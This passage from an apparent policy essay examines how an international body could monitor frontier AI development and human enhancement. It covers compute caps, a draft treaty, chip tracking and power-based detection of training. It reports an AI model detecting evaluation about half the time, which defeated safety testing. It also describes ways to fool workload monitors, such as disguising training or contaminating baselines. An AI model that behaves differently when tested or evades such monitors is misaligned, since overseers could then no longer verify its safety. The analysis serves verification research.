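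Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). These are medians with wide uncertainty. The effect is modest partly because engineers could keep working with older models during the wait. Lifland wants a longer wait, but would prefer to limit the compute that companies use for AI research.

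Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller. It will try a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company maintains it throughout. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates from his model that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects that is slightly too low. Both may be right, since a six-week delay can lose a company its lead without slowing the whole industry much.

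Some critics think any such slowdown is inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving a little more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Some researchers have drafted a treaty to halt work on it worldwide.

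David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He means that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A bill of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million.

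Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers much of this objection. But a smaller rival would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. Sacks also argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI set the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). They can, and to some extent they have. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, but without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards. A company that cannot see what its rivals are doing has little reason to stay slow for long. A common rule would help, even if the companies proposing it also stand to profit.

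### Why a cap needs a good measure

A yearly growth limit requires a scale on which one model can be, say, 50% more capable than another, and no such scale exists. A threshold is easier to define because it requires only a way to tell which models are above it. A waiting period is easier still, since somebody only has to judge whether a model is significantly better than the last one.

Compute is the obvious measure because inspectors can count chips. But if engineers tripled what they got from each chip every year, a company with the same chips would have the equivalent of nine times the compute after two years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar point from a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

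Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to compare how well their models predict unseen text. For each piece of text, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to what actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the log-perplexity, and a lower figure is better. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects another large change at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave what came next a probability of 37%, and the newer model 47%. Developers would agree not to go below a given score until they could monitor such models well enough.

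Small differences on this scale matter a lot, so the test would have to be precise and the same for everyone. OpenAI currently uses its own internal code as the test material, so the test is neither public nor shared. Pachocki also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without improving its score. Suppose a rule allowed measured capability to grow by 50% a year, while better reasoning multiplied capability by a further 1.5 each year that the test missed. After three years, models would be about 11 times as capable, but their measured capability would have grown only 3.4 times.

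A poor measure would also lead companies to put more effort into whatever it missed, and the limit might restrict a model that predicted text well but could do little harm. States that suspected each other of exploiting the gaps would have less reason to hold back. Penalties would not help much, because exploiting the gaps would not break the rule.

Rules that require proof of safety need a second measure, one of safety itself, which may be even less reliable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers found that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model detected that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also doubts that a law could specify a written risk report that would be hard for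 a reluctant company to game.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman have since argued for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to humans, which could rise as human abilities grow. Brain enhancement would then loosen the limit on AI, giving companies that want to build more powerful systems a reason to promote implants. The body would also have to decide whether to compare AI with the average person or with the most enhanced one. This link between the two technologies is a better argument for discussing them in one forum than any that Faggella gives. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal names no one to check compliance and no consequence for a breach.

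### One plan or several

Running each experiment only once would save money, as Faggella hopes, but people might not notice if that experiment went wrong. CERN deliberately duplicates some of its work. Two separate teams built the ATLAS and CMS detectors to different designs, and physicists trusted the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 partly because both teams found it. A body that directed all research could commit the whole world to one mistaken idea about how to make AI safe.

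The usual reply is to let several projects compete under common rules. OpenAI wants many companies to succeed under shared standards that allow different technical approaches, and Bostrom's model works with one company or several. Whether this is safer depends on the task. If each project has a 50% chance of finding a reliable way to monitor superintelligence, three independent projects have an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds and can share its method with the others. But if each has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, having three projects instead of one raises the chance of at least one disaster from 10% to 27%. The common rules would have to cut each project's risk to about 3.5% to match the risk of a single project.

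There is a case for having many teams work on safety research and very few build superintelligence. Research on human enhancement can be more varied, because if one country's implant proves harmful, other countries can learn from that before they copy it.

Common rules can also lead every project to make the same mistake. If every project relied on perplexity, they would all fail to detect gains from better reasoning. The body could require two unrelated measures and let each project choose how to prove its safety, but its inspectors would then have to compare very different kinds of evidence.

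## How AI development would be monitored

Faggella left the choice of proxies for AI development to others, and most people who have since worked on the problem start with hardware. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill a building, give off heat and use as much electricity as a town. Satellites can photograph the building, and meters can measure the electricity. Algorithms are much harder to monitor, because a better way to train a model can be stored in a short file or remembered by one person.

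OpenAI took the same approach in 2023, when it called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would inspect and audit every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make this practical.

Inspectors would begin with what they can count and move on to what they have to ask about:

1. Owners declare their chips.
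2. The body tracks new chips from the factory, which exposes owners who declare too few.
3. Inspectors visit the sites to confirm that the chips are there.
4. They check what the chips are computing.
5. They interview researchers, who may know about work that no sensor can detect.
6. Governments protect whistleblowers, who may reveal sites that nobody declared.

### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors uranium and plutonium in a similar way. A state declares its nuclear material, and each plant keeps accounts of it. If a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure only 100 kg, they have to find out whether the other 10 kg was mismeasured or stolen.

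The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* lists this as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg in less enriched uranium. The missing 10 kg of plutonium would therefore be enough for a bomb.

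The agency also sets target times for detection. An older IAEA glossary, hosted by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), gives one month for material that could go straight into a bomb, three months if that material is in spent reactor fuel, and one year for uranium that needs further enrichment. These targets apply where inspectors have not ruled out hidden nuclear activities. They roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that this estimate assumes the state has already built and tested the weapon's other parts. The American think tank FDD (2017) points out that missing a target is not evidence of cheating.

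For AI, the significant quantity would be the number of chips that could finish a forbidden training run before inspectors noticed. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, since they have serial numbers and none are lost in processing. But engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same chip, so the significant quantity would fall over time, while a kilogram of plutonium stays about as dangerous from one year to the next.

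Under the nuclear model, the IAEA also inspects only selected facilities that the United States and China volunteer, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Its 2024 conclusions for the two countries covered only those facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI body that accepted the same terms could miss the projects most likely to build superintelligence.

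### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Its members meet every five years to review it and are supposed to exchange information about their research, but no treaty body checks what they report.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Other states could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed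 one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

States later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets.

In his goals essay on Emerj, Faggella wants monitoring to catch "rogue or revolting groups". The Soviet case suggests that a member government that cheats may be more dangerous than such groups, because it can protect its project with soldiers, secrecy laws and false statements.

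Like laboratory equipment in biology, AI chips can be used for harmless or dangerous work. A chip that runs a medical chatbot could also help train a superintelligence. The main difference is that large training runs need equipment that is far more conspicuous than a germ laboratory's. Monitoring depends on this difference, which shrinks as better algorithms reduce the amount of equipment needed for training.

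### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan for inspecting AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty with commentary. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

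The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. At first, they alone would sit on its Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body, which would coordinate the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

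The main limits use FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
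| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |

Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the last rule by accident. The ban on training is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt projects such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

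Governments would have 120 days to find every chip cluster above the limit and bring it into a monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. But under the timetable in the plan's appendix, inspectors would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The remaining clusters would take up to two years, so the 120-day legal deadline looks unrealistic for them.

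The treaty would also ban some research, because AI could otherwise keep improving on the same number of chips. The ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement has many weaknesses. Governments lack the political will to sign, and the world would lose some benefits of better AI. The United States would give up its lead. Governments might misuse the power to monitor researchers, although Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny. Chips would remain in use, so a state that broke out of the agreement could move quickly. A new kind of AI that needed few chips could defeat the system.

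They are also unsure whether inspectors could tell what people were using existing models for. This seemed manageable in August 2025 because models did not yet appear able to contribute much to building superintelligence. The problem is more urgent now that AI agents help build new AI.

The voting rule creates another weakness because a surprise visit to a suspected site, which the draft calls a challenge inspection, needs consensus on the Executive Council. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could block a complaint about its biological weapons. Even after approval, the inspected state could reject individual inspectors, and each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has ever requested one (Scher, 2026,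 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The draft relies instead on permanent inspectors at declared sites and on each country's own spies.

### How long a forbidden run would take

The length of a training run is its total number of operations divided by the combined speed of its chips. An H100 can reach almost 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 1,000 chips would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen chips would need about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate 11.7 days and two years, because they assume less precise arithmetic and chips that spend less time idle.

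Now suppose that better algorithms achieve the same result with a tenth of the operations.

| Chips | Before the gain (10²⁴ FLOP) | After the gain (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months |

If the limit stayed at 10²⁴, developers could legally train models that would previously have taken 10²⁵. To keep banning the same capability, the limit would have to fall to 10²³. To keep a small hidden cluster five years away from that capability, the number of chips allowed outside monitored sites would have to fall from 16 to one or two.

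Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about two years, but it can come faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. This is the best argument for the research bans, because without them the limits would soon have to cover ordinary computers.

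The IAEA's method gives a similar result. If inspectors needed 30 days to notice a hidden cluster, the tenfold gain would cut the significant quantity from about 960 chips to 96. If they needed a year, the quantity would fall from about 80 to eight, below the draft's limit of 16. After the gain, inspectors would therefore have to be faster as well as more thorough.

A higher limit on training compute would be easier to enforce, but it would let everyone legally build much more powerful AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit training compute. One bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and two ban runs above 10²⁷. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but less than three days to reach 10²⁴.

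### Declaring and tracking the chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip and follow it to a declared site. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

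Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect investigators to trace all but about a million of the rest. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China.

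Inspectors could also look for the data centres that house the chips. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and has large water-cooled chillers that inspectors can recognise in satellite images. A site with 1,000 often uses air-cooled equipment, which is harder to distinguish. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling outside, and they use about as much electricity as an ordinary business, of which there are millions.

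These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Since 10,000 chips could break the draft's limit in three days, satellites alone cannot enforce it. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that it would miss.

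*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training could make computing clusters dangerous in combination even if each is too small to matter alone. A limit on each cluster would then achieve little unless inspectors could also detect clusters working together.

### Checking what the chips compute

Site visits need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them "currently deployable", but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA supplements its visits with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A body monitoring AI could do the same, although cameras cannot show what chips are computing.

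Electricity use can help show whether chips are training an AI model. A large training run alternates about once a second between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication between chips, which uses less. Answering users' questions has no such regular rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software was 97% accurate at distinguishing training from answering questions and from work unrelated to AI.

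However, operators can disguise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a detector that uses counters built into the chips and is 98% accurate, but it caught only 43% of training under one disguise it had not been trained on. The operator also controls the hardware that contains the counters.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a system that learns what permitted work looks like in a GPU's supply current and flags everything else, so monitors don't need to predict every way of disguising forbidden work. On one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

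An operator could hide some training by contaminating the baseline, the samples of permitted work used to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to a baseline of 340 samples, the system completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no other alarms that might have warned an inspector. An operator would therefore have a strong motive to cheat on the day inspectors recorded the baseline.

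Inspectors may have to use one power meter for a whole data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a day of monitoring still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small tests, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

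The daily false-alarm rate was 0.1%, which would mean about one false alarm a day across 1,000 data centres. That seems manageable, but the method still needs a trial in a real data centre. It detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

Inspectors could repeat parts of a run to learn what it computed. The operator would declare the code, data and results at regular intervals, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments. If 5% of the segments were falsely declared, 60 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided each check was reliable.

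Replaying declared work does not reveal work that the operator left out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to address this by recording all traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes that a computer derives from data. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matched the codes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest operator could also get past replay by producing a text by other means and then computing a record that fits the declared model.

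*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using six largely independent monitoring methods, because each has gaps. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. The paper predicts that states will be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The table shows how developed the main tools are.

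| Tool | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Serial numbers and sales records | An international register that includes older chips |
| Site inspection | Methods from nuclear and chemical treaties | Enough inspectors with AI expertise |
| Power sensors | Tests on single chips and simulations | Trials in large data centres |
| Traffic recording | Designs | Equipment that rival states both trust |
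| Repeating declared work | Research methods | Protection against faked records |
| Monitoring inside chips | Basic security features | Versions that can resist a government |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Working programmes in other fields | Protection across borders |

Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring inside chips needs another two to five years of development. Until then, their treaty would give inspectors continuous access to the chips and require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

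### Monitoring people and ideas

Research is harder to detect than a large training run. About half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, according to a study that Scher cites. A research group could do such work within the draft treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored chips.

A secret team that discovered a new method would still need a large cluster to make full use of it. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. AI tools could do most of this review and alert a person only when they found a possible violation. But inspectors would have to confirm that the company had submitted the code it used and that nobody had tricked the AI tools.

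Inspectors may learn things from interviews that they cannot learn from code. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could talk to many of them. The draft would allow a researcher's government to supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but few researchers would report a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

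A whistleblower can wait for a safer moment to report. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families and cancels any contract that would silence them. Governments could also pay for information. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The chance that a secret project leaks rises with the number of people who know about it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 staff would have an 18% chance. AI that automates research could therefore make whistleblowing a weaker safeguard, because a secret project would need fewer people.

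Even the first figure may be too optimistic. By the same calculation, somebody would have exposed the Soviet weapons programme almost immediately. People in secret programmes do not act independently, since their employers select them for loyalty and their colleagues watch them. Many also believe in the work. A whistleblower programme would probably work better against a company than against a determined government.

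### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector who can confirm what a company is training may also be able to steal the trained model. Governments have further reasons to refuse access, because some data centres serve armies and intelligence agencies. An enemy could also use a register of data centre locations to choose targets.

Under the draft treaty, a company would have to show inspectors all its training code and data before any training run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and the system would log their access. But the technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it learned, unfiltered, so companies in each country would have good reason to worry about what reached the other country's government.

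The same rule could endanger whistleblowers. The draft requires the technical body to protect their identities, but also forbids it from withholding information relevant to compliance from either government. A report from an engineer in a secret Chinese project could therefore go straight to the government running the project. At a minimum, the treaty should exempt names and other identifying details from the rule.

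Rival states have agreed on inspections that limit what inspectors see. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the plants. Similarly, a power meter outside a data centre can indicate that a model is being trained without revealing the model itself.

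For closer checks, Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides would physically secure. The operator would load its code and data into a cluster, which would output only the result of the check. Each government would learn whether the other had complied, but not how good the other's AI was. Both sides would first have to convince themselves that the cluster contained no hidden device, which is difficult with modern chips.

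Secrecy also limits how much inspectors can verify with such tools, because they are easier to deceive when they are allowed to see less. At the most sensitive sites, the draft would permit more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Armed forces would probably block the treaty without that concession, but a military data centre is also one of the first places where a government might hide a forbidden project.

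## How human enhancement would be monitored

The proxies Faggella calls for in his Emerj essay on goals would have to cover human enhancement as well as AI. Monitoring of AI can start with chips, but enhancements share no such ingredient. Stimulant tablets, brain implants and edited embryos come from different suppliers and are handled by different people, so each would need its own proxy.

### What enhancement can do in late 2026

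Drugs are the easiest form of enhancement to study because researchers can compare them with a placebo. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones et al., 2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations, and d-amphetamine had no effect. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The largest effect was on recall under methylphenidate, at 0.43. An earlier analysis, cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, also found that methylphenidate helped memory but found no significant gain in attention.

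These gains may not carry over to harder work. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers one of the same three drugs or a placebo and had them solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People on the drugs spent longer and tried more moves but chose less valuable sets. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. A government that gave stimulants to its best scientists might therefore gain less than it expected.

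Electrical brain stimulation can improve one ability at the expense of another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which stimulating one part of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically. Stimulating a different part had the opposite effects.

Brain implants achieve much more, but so far only for patients. In March 2026, Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) announced that Chinese regulators had approved an implant called NEO after a trial with 32 cases. It helps partly paralysed adults grasp objects (Isaacs-Thomas, *ICYMI*, 2026). In November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink start a pivotal trial, the kind that a company normally completes before it applies to sell a device. The participants will have ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses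 people (Dent, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). More than 30 people have Neuralink implants, but the device is still experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects figures on how well the company's implant works, which come from Neuralink itself. An able-bodied person with a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits of information per second, and several participants have matched that with the implant. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute. If these figures are right, the implant lets a paralysed person use a computer about as fast as anyone else, but a healthy customer would gain little from the brain surgery.

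Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already select embryos by paying a company to give each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. In an idealised case, the top-scoring embryo's expected advantage over the average one is 15 × √(*r*²/2) × *m* IQ points. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. Dividing by two accounts for siblings differing less than strangers do. The last term, *m*, is how many standard deviations the top score is above the average, about 1.54 for ten embryos and 1.87 for twenty.

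With ten embryos and a score that explains 5% of the variation, the gain is 3.7 IQ points. Doubling the number of embryos raises it only to 4.4. A 2019 study by Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a realistic gain of about 2.5. In 2024, the *Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, had told undercover reporters that it could deliver more than six. A gain of six points from ten embryos would require a score that explains 13.5% of the variation. A proper trial would take many years because the children would have to grow up before anyone could test them.

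Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Nobody has used it to raise intelligence, and a few edits would have almost no effect because intelligence depends on many variants that each contribute very little. Editing can also damage DNA elsewhere or change only some of an embryo's cells.

All this is far from the drastic enhancement that Faggella envisions, so a body founded now would have time to build up its monitoring before very powerful enhancements existed.

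### Where monitors could look

| Technology | Where monitors could observe it | Where people could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Factories, prescriptions, customs | Online sales, other people's prescriptions |
| Electrical stimulation | Headset manufacturers | Home-made devices |
| Brain implants | Trial registers, device approvals, hospitals | Military hospitals, new software for an approved implant |
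| Embryo selection | IVF clinics, genetic laboratories | Analysis of the data in another country |
| Heritable editing | IVF clinics, ethics committees | Private clinics in permissive countries |

Prescription records would be a poor measure of drug use. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* cites a count of 142 substances that people take to improve their thinking, of which only 17% are prescribed drugs. Prescription totals also don't show whether patients take the pills themselves or sell them to students. UK prescriptions for methylphenidate rose by 56% between 2007 and 2013, according to *The impact of neuroscience on society*. The health regulator attributed the rise to treatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but also saw potential for misuse.

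Implants are relatively easy to observe because they require a surgical team, a hospital and years of follow-up. Monitors would have to check the software as well as the surgery, since an update might give an approved implant a new purpose.

Embryo selection is the form of enhancement that is hardest to detect afterwards. The child has an ordinary genome that the parents could have produced by chance, so no medical test would reveal the choice. Monitors would have to rely on clinics and laboratories, which parents can bypass. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by polygenic score, but the *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some couples had obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company for ranking.

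Companies can also move abroad. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American start-up that wants to edit embryos to prevent disease, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. US law bars the FDA from reviewing an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

### The existing international rules

| Instrument | Main rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
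| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 (1997) | No heritable changes to the human genome; other changes only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Binds about 30 European states |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) | Governments should ban human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity | Not binding |
| World Health Organization (WHO) framework on genome editing (2021) | Standards for national oversight, alongside a register of trials | Not binding |
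| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology (2025) | Neurotechnology should respect human rights from design to disposal | Not binding |

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention comes closest to a rule against enhancement. It covers adults as well as embryos, so a doctor who edited a healthy athlete's muscle cells to make them stronger would break it even though no child could inherit the change. It does not cover drugs, implants or embryo selection, which don't modify the genome. The convention has no inspectors and leaves enforcement to each state's courts. The United States and China have not joined, nor have Britain, which found the convention too strict, and Germany, which found it too lax.

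The cloning declaration came out of a failed attempt at a binding treaty. In 2001, France and Germany asked the UN to ban reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Hardly any government disagreed, but the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, China and others wanted to keep legal. In 2003, a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005, the General Assembly adopted the declaration instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The United States voted for it and China voted against it.

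Supporters of the wider ban therefore lost the narrow one that nearly everyone would have accepted. Negotiators on enhancement could make the same mistake by insisting on one treaty for everything from stimulants to edited embryos. A treaty against heritable editing alone would have a better chance of being adopted.

UNESCO's member states adopted its recommendation, the newest of the four, in November 2025 after six years of work. Investment in neurotechnology had risen by 700% between 2014 and 2021 (Smedley, 2025). UNESCO justifies a global standard partly on the grounds that data from which someone could infer a person's mental state can cross the world in milliseconds. The recommendation addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments, but it is not legally binding on any of them, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology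 ethics*.

The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and the Trump administration announced in 2025 that the country would also leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

### How the edited babies came to light

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The fathers had HIV, but clinics can already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm. Lifelong resistance was therefore closer to an enhancement than to a necessary treatment.

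A journalist, rather than an inspector, discovered the project. On 25 November 2018, Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* reported finding an entry for it in China's clinical trial register. He Jiankui had submitted the entry on 8 November, after the twins' birth. He had also prepared publicity videos and given the Associated Press an interview, so he clearly intended to reveal the work himself. Three days after Regalado's story, he defended the work before an angry audience of scientists in Hong Kong.

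A Chinese court later found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had known of the pregnancy for months. Some tried to dissuade him, but none warned the public.

A register of trials lists only what researchers choose to enter. He Jiankui registered his trial because he wanted recognition, and the entry gave a journalist useful evidence. A clinic that sold gene editing to rich parents, or a military laboratory, would have no reason to register. Suppliers and IVF laboratories could make registers more useful by refusing to work on any project that lacked a registration number issued before it began. But forged paperwork got past checks in Shenzhen and might get past this one too.

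The WHO set up an expert committee within weeks of the scandal. The WHO's register of genome-editing trials draws on national registers, so it has the same gaps. In 2021 the committee proposed a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe editing. This may prove more valuable than the register, because in this case people already had the missing information but did not know whom to tell.

### Anti-doping

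Sport has the most developed international system for policing enhancement. Governments and the Olympic movement fund the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, and more than 190 states have joined a UNESCO treaty that supports its work. Rival states accept the same list of banned substances and let officials take blood and urine from their citizens.

WADA revises its Prohibited List every year, which makes the list a working example of the "living set of standards" that Faggella wants. WADA may ban a substance that meets two of three criteria, which are that it improves performance, endangers health, or violates the spirit of sport. Some substances are banned at all times and others only during the competition period, which normally starts at 11:59 p.m. the night before the event, according to Bermuda Broadcasting Company's *2027 WADA Prohibited List to take effect on January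 1st*.

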